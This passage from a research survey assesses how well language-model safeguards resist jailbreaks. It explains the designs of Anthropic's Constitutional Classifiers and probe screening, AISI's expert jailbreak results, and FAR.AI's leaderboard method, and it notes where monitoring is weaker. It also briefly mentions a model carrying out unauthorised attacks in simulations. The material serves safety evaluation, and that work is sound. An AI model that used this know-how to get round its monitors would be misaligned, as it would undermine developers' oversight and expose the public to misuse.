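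Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found much the same in 12 open reasoning models. One of them, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions when it reasoned for 100 tokens and about 75% when it reasoned for 16,000. On harmful requests, more reasoning made almost no difference.

They also found that longer reasoning can make a model less safe when attackers can read that reasoning, as they can with some models. A model may write something harmful in its reasoning and then leave it out of its answer. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing something prohibited, the chance of revealing it would be about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. In their tests, the share of cases in which one model's reasoning stayed free of planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. Such a lapse does less damage if the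 attacker needs the model to act on the instruction, because the final answer may still ignore it.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, so it helps most in models that are already robust. If so, reasoning would supplement adversarial training but be a poor substitute for it.

Reasoning improves the outlook for language-model safeguards more clearly than model size does. Image researchers also tried using extra computation during classification, without clear gains. In language models, reasoning has helped in many tests, mostly where the rule is clear, though better attacks may still reduce the gains.

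### No successful attack, or attacks that cost too much

Cryptographers rate a cipher by its work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues want to rate language models the same way. They think defenders should try to make attacks require more resources than realistic attackers have, instead of aiming for perfect robustness.

Suppose a fraudster earns $50 from each successful jailbreak and pays $1 per attempt. If 10% of attempts work, a success costs $10 on average and the fraud is profitable. If 1% work, a success costs $100 and the fraud loses money, although an attacker who kept trying would still eventually get through. Someone who values one answer at a million dollars would keep trying unless fewer than one attempt in a million worked. Making attacks unprofitable can therefore be enough against spam and fraud, which need many successes, but preventing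 rare catastrophic misuse comes close to requiring that no attack succeeds.

This distinction explains much of the disagreement about progress. Some researchers point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see hardly any improvement against the worst ones, which matter more as models become more capable. In his post, Rando attributes most of the practical improvement to closed systems with many parts.

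Jailbreaking the models that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested doesn't yet take much compute. Their gradient attacks took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics chip for 200 requests, or one to three minutes each. The compute needed varied up to fivefold between kinds of harm within a single model, so an average can hide how little is needed for the most dangerous kind. Developers also can't count on a jailbreak making the answers worse. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaks reduce performance less as models become more capable.

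Results from image classifiers are directly relevant to the goal of preventing every successful attack, because robust accuracy ignores how much computation an attack takes. They are much less useful for estimating the resources an attack requires, because the leaderboards never recorded what attackers used.

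## How language-model safeguards have held up so far

Testers who attack chatbots usually record how many hours or dollars a jailbreak took. By that measure, the best safeguards have improved a great deal since 2024, but expert attackers still get past them. By December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

### Constitutional Classifiers

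Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. These are language models that read a chatbot's conversations and stop the chatbot when prohibited content appears. The "constitution" is a written description of what the chatbot may and may not help with, in this case on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model uses it to write many harmless and harmful conversations, and the classifiers learn from these to tell the two apart. To change the rules, Anthropic edits the description and generates new examples.

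The first version had two classifiers. One read the user's prompt, and the other read the chatbot's answer as it appeared, without seeing the prompt. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who built it, reported promising results from thousands of hours of attacks by human testers. But the classifiers increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of requests from Claude's users.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a successor that needs much less computation. The first of its two stages is a linear probe, which uses numbers the chatbot has already computed. As a language model produces each token, every layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total suggests harmful content. For an open model with 27 billion weights, the probe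 takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a small separate classifier with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe is awkward because each conversation has only one label, while the probe has to score every token as it appears. Harmful conversations often begin harmlessly, and a probe that learned to flag such openings would also flag many innocent conversations. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to address this. They average the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop the conversation. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores +10, the average is −1.25. They also weight each position in the training loss in proportion to e raised to its averaged score, so a position averaging +3 counts about 150 times as much as one averaging −2. The probe can therefore score the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless with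 little effect on the loss, as long as its score rises later. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation increases the loss a lot.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the conversation to a separate classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. About 5.5% of real traffic reached this classifier. It reads the prompt and the answer together because context helps it judge the answer. The system then combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

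The two stages also make fairly different mistakes, which makes a second layer worth having. Cunningham and colleagues compared them on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. The probe's scores matched the separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other, and the probe and classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone.

To test each design, Anthropic asked people to find jailbreaks that would get Claude to answer eight questions about these weapons, and paid bounties for successes. An answer counted if an automatic grader gave it at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. The team called a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions.

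| Design | Computation (separate reading = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Users' requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer read separately | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Read together, with a small classifier screening for a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 0.036% |
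| Read together, with a probe screening for a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% |

Human testers attacked the design with the probe for an estimated 1,736 hours. One tester found a high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours, but nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions. Testers found four such jailbreaks against the design that read prompts and answers separately, after 27 hours on average.

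The probe design adds less than 1% to computation, compared with about 23% for the older design, assuming that figure still held. The gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the oldest and newest designs were equally robust, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to the newest about 15% of the time. The evidence for reading prompts and answers together is firmer. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against the three designs that do so, less than half the rate for the older design.

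The refusal rate also improved less than it first seems. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests. The new rate is still low, at about 500 refusals per million requests.

Some attackers are stronger than the people who work for bounties. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with the small screening classifier, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

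### Hours of expert work

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI compared how long its expert testers needed to get a universal jailbreak for requests about biological weapons working on two leading systems released six months apart. The earlier system took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness was enough. The later one took more than 7 hours and needed a new jailbreak, which worked about as well as the old one.

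The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The arithmetic is right, but the figure compares one pair of systems in one of the domains that companies defend most heavily, so it is not an average for the industry.

AISI emphasised that the progress was uneven. Its testers often found it much easier to get help with harmful requests outside biology, and some systems answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies said that his team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some companies and about five hours for those from others.

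Companies can't rely on more capable models being safer. Using data from a public competition in which people attacked AI systems, AISI compared how well models did on hard science questions with how often attacks on them succeeded. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them. Ehghaghi and colleagues likewise found that making a model larger does little on its own to improve robustness.

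AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and easy to get, giving governments and companies time to prepare. On that view, a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours is useful if it keeps out most people, even though AISI can still get through.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

The hours an expert needs to break a safeguard depend on the expert, so they are a poor way to compare companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) ran the same attacks on every model and estimated how many dollars an attacker would need to find a universal jailbreak. The FAR.AI team tested models from four companies in June and July 2026, using the same interfaces as paying customers.

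Researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software that combines them. More than 100 million combinations are valid, too many to test, so the software chose 1,000 at random. An experienced tester put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work.

The attacks had to get answers to harmful requests in five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyber attacks. Half of the requests were technical questions that are harmful whoever asks them, and two outside specialists reviewed each of these. The other half openly stated a harmful purpose.

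Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues filtered the attacks in stages. They first tried each one on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if at least four attempts succeeded. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 other requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half. Finally, they ran the attacks that were left on all 72 requests and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75%. The filter probably discarded few universal jailbreaks, since an attack that works on 75% of requests would pass the eight-request screen about 97% of the time.

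| Model | Company | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by the tester | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

On the weaker models, attacks chosen by an experienced tester worked much better than random ones. More than three quarters of the chosen attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. The chosen attacks didn't reveal new kinds of weakness, however, since they nearly always did well on a model in the same domains as the random attacks.

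The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower limit on what a search would cost if a universal jailbreak exists among the combinations, not what FAR.AI spent. Finding none in 1,000 random attacks doesn't show that there are none, because even if three combinations in every 1,000 worked, a random sample of that size would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues treat them as a way to rank models, not as the price a real attacker would pay.

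Grading errors made it harder for an attack to count as universal than the 75% threshold suggests. Timm and colleagues compared their automatic graders with human judgements of 600 responses. The graders wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but they missed 23.6% of the real successes. If they missed that share for every attack, one that worked on 80% of requests would have scored about 61%, and an attack would have had to work on about 98% to reach 75%. Some of the attacks that fell short, on the strong models as well as the weak ones, may therefore have been universal jailbreaks by the team's own definition.

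Timm and colleagues call their test a "Minimal Standard". A model that fails it is vulnerable to attacks that other companies have already learned to stop, and one that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks. The team left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They note that adaptive attacks can be especially effective on the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop working. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, also stressed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. The team also did not check whether the models' answers were accurate enough to help anybody.

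The leaderboard's firmest result is therefore the large gap between companies. All four knew about these kinds of attack, and two had stopped them. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards come from more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic began using with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July. A company's newer models weren't always safer. The tester's chosen attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in every other domain Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

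### Expert attacks on the models that scored zero

Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreaks for two older models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. But Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes how AISI's experts had already found one for GPT-5.5, which got prohibited help on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. It took them six hours, according to the news report *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the fix worked.

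The same thing happened with the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published at the model's launch on July 9, covers several rounds of testing in which AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and AISI tried again. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks in every round, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks in which the model searched for software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit them, and they didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak that AISI reported before the launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

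OpenAI had already run automated searches for such jailbreaks, using over 700,000 hours on data-centre graphics chips, or about 80 years on a single chip. It tested the best jailbreak from these searches on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened them, 0%. Four private testing firms also spent more than a month on the model, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found. AISI still got past the safeguards, so the 0% is good evidence that they stop the jailbreak OpenAI tested, but little evidence that they would stop a new one.

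AISI's results are consistent with the leaderboard's zero. AISI's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Ordinary attackers don't have that access, and neither did FAR.AI's testers. FAR.AI also ran its attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI had blocked the jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI's successes were all in the cyber domain, where OpenAI's monitoring is weaker. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology conversations and 80.6% of the cyber ones.

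Expert results for the two Claude models are less severe, but they come from different kinds of test. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026), the security company 0DIN, which pays people for reports of weaknesses, describes running its collection of known jailbreaks on each new Claude model. It found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The 91 for Opus 4.8 and FAR.AI's zero can both be right if most of 0DIN's jailbreaks worked only on some requests, or on topics that Anthropic guards less closely than weapons and cyber attacks. The decline is encouraging, but 0DIN's test is also fixed, so patches for known jailbreaks could account for much of it.

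The gap between fixed and adaptive tests is wider for language models than the gap between AutoAttack and adaptive attacks was for image classifiers. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got perfect scores on a fixed test, but AISI's experts broke each of them completely in at least one domain. Part of the reason is that AutoAttack uses gradients to guide its attacks, while a fixed set of prompts has no such guidance. A low score on a fixed set of prompts is good evidence that a model is easy to misuse, but a perfect score is much weaker evidence that it isn't.

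These tests cover models released up to July 2026. In August, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, they have the same safeguards as the July versions, so the July results probably apply to them too. AISI has also tested the newer GPT-6 Astra, and in September it reported how often the model carried out unauthorised attacks of its own in simulations, which is a different risk from users getting past its safeguards.

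### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only a few trusted partners could use. Within days, researchers at Amazon reported that they had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and had written code showing how to exploit one of them.

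On June 12 the US government put export controls on both models. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those who work at Anthropic (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

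Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass had been minor. In the company's tests, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but it says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. On June 30 Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The leaderboard's test two weeks later didn't find one either, though it used only fixed attacks.

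Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and says it succeeds more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would reach only harmless material. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and had made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

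OpenAI made a similar choice a few days later. Its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for its earlier models. OpenAI admits that this can get in the way of legitimate users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Neither company says how many harmless requests its new settings block, so outsiders can't measure how much some of the recent improvement in robustness hinders legitimate users.

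The US government didn't stop GPT-5.6, although AISI had found universal jailbreaks in it and Amazon's technique had unlocked only a narrow kind of behaviour in Fable 5. The news site Forkast called this a "policy asymmetry" and suggested that the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks might be more serious. The two cases are hard to compare because AISI had privileged access, OpenAI had blocked the jailbreaks AISI reported, and there was no agreed scale for comparing them.

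The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has drafted a system for rating jailbreaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The system scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing new scores 0 on the first measure, which limits its overall rating. The forum is taking comments on the first version until December 21 and advises against relying on it before then.

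The CIFAR-10 tests use a fixed budget, but the forum's scale depends on judgement and its baseline shifts as models improve. A score of 3 in 2028 therefore won't mean the same as a 3 in 2026.

### Compared with the image record

Published defences for language models seem to do about as badly as published image defences, of which 2 in 32 held up. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) re-tested a range of language-model defences with adaptive attacks, which got past most of them.

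How well deployed safeguards have held up depends on what companies claim for them. Judged against the claim that no universal jailbreak exists, they have done worse than image defences, because AISI had broken every system it tested by December 2025 and broke GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. Companies now claim less. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and OpenAI expects every model to have some universal jailbreaks and aims to make them hard to find. Safeguards have met that standard much better. The image defences that survived re-testing also came with modest claims.

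The rate of improvement is harder to compare. The time AISI's experts needed to get past safeguards grew about 40-fold in six months, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. That looks far faster than the image record, where the odds of a correct answer grew 57% a year even in the early period. The jump in expert time may correspond to those early years, when simple fixes brought large gains. At the same pace, expert time would have reached nearly 300 hours six months later, but in 2026 AISI's testers needed six hours for GPT-5.5 and often only hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

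Those two results don't show that the trend has stopped, because they were for cyber attacks and AISI's testers had unusual access to GPT-5.6. To find out whether it has stopped, AISI would have to repeat the biology test on newer systems, with the same access.

The gap between robust and normal performance is the image-classifier base rate that transfers least well to language models, because a chatbot's safeguards have no single figure like the best image classifier's robust accuracy of about 74%. Bounty hunters found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 queries against the best version of Constitutional Classifiers. But a universal jailbreak defeats a safeguard on most requests in the domain it targets until the company finds and blocks it.

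The loss on ordinary inputs looks smaller for language models. The record image classifier loses about six points of clean accuracy, while Anthropic's system refuses one request in 2,000. But that refusal rate is for weapons questions on an earlier Claude model, before Anthropic widened the safety margin for cyber requests on Fable 5.
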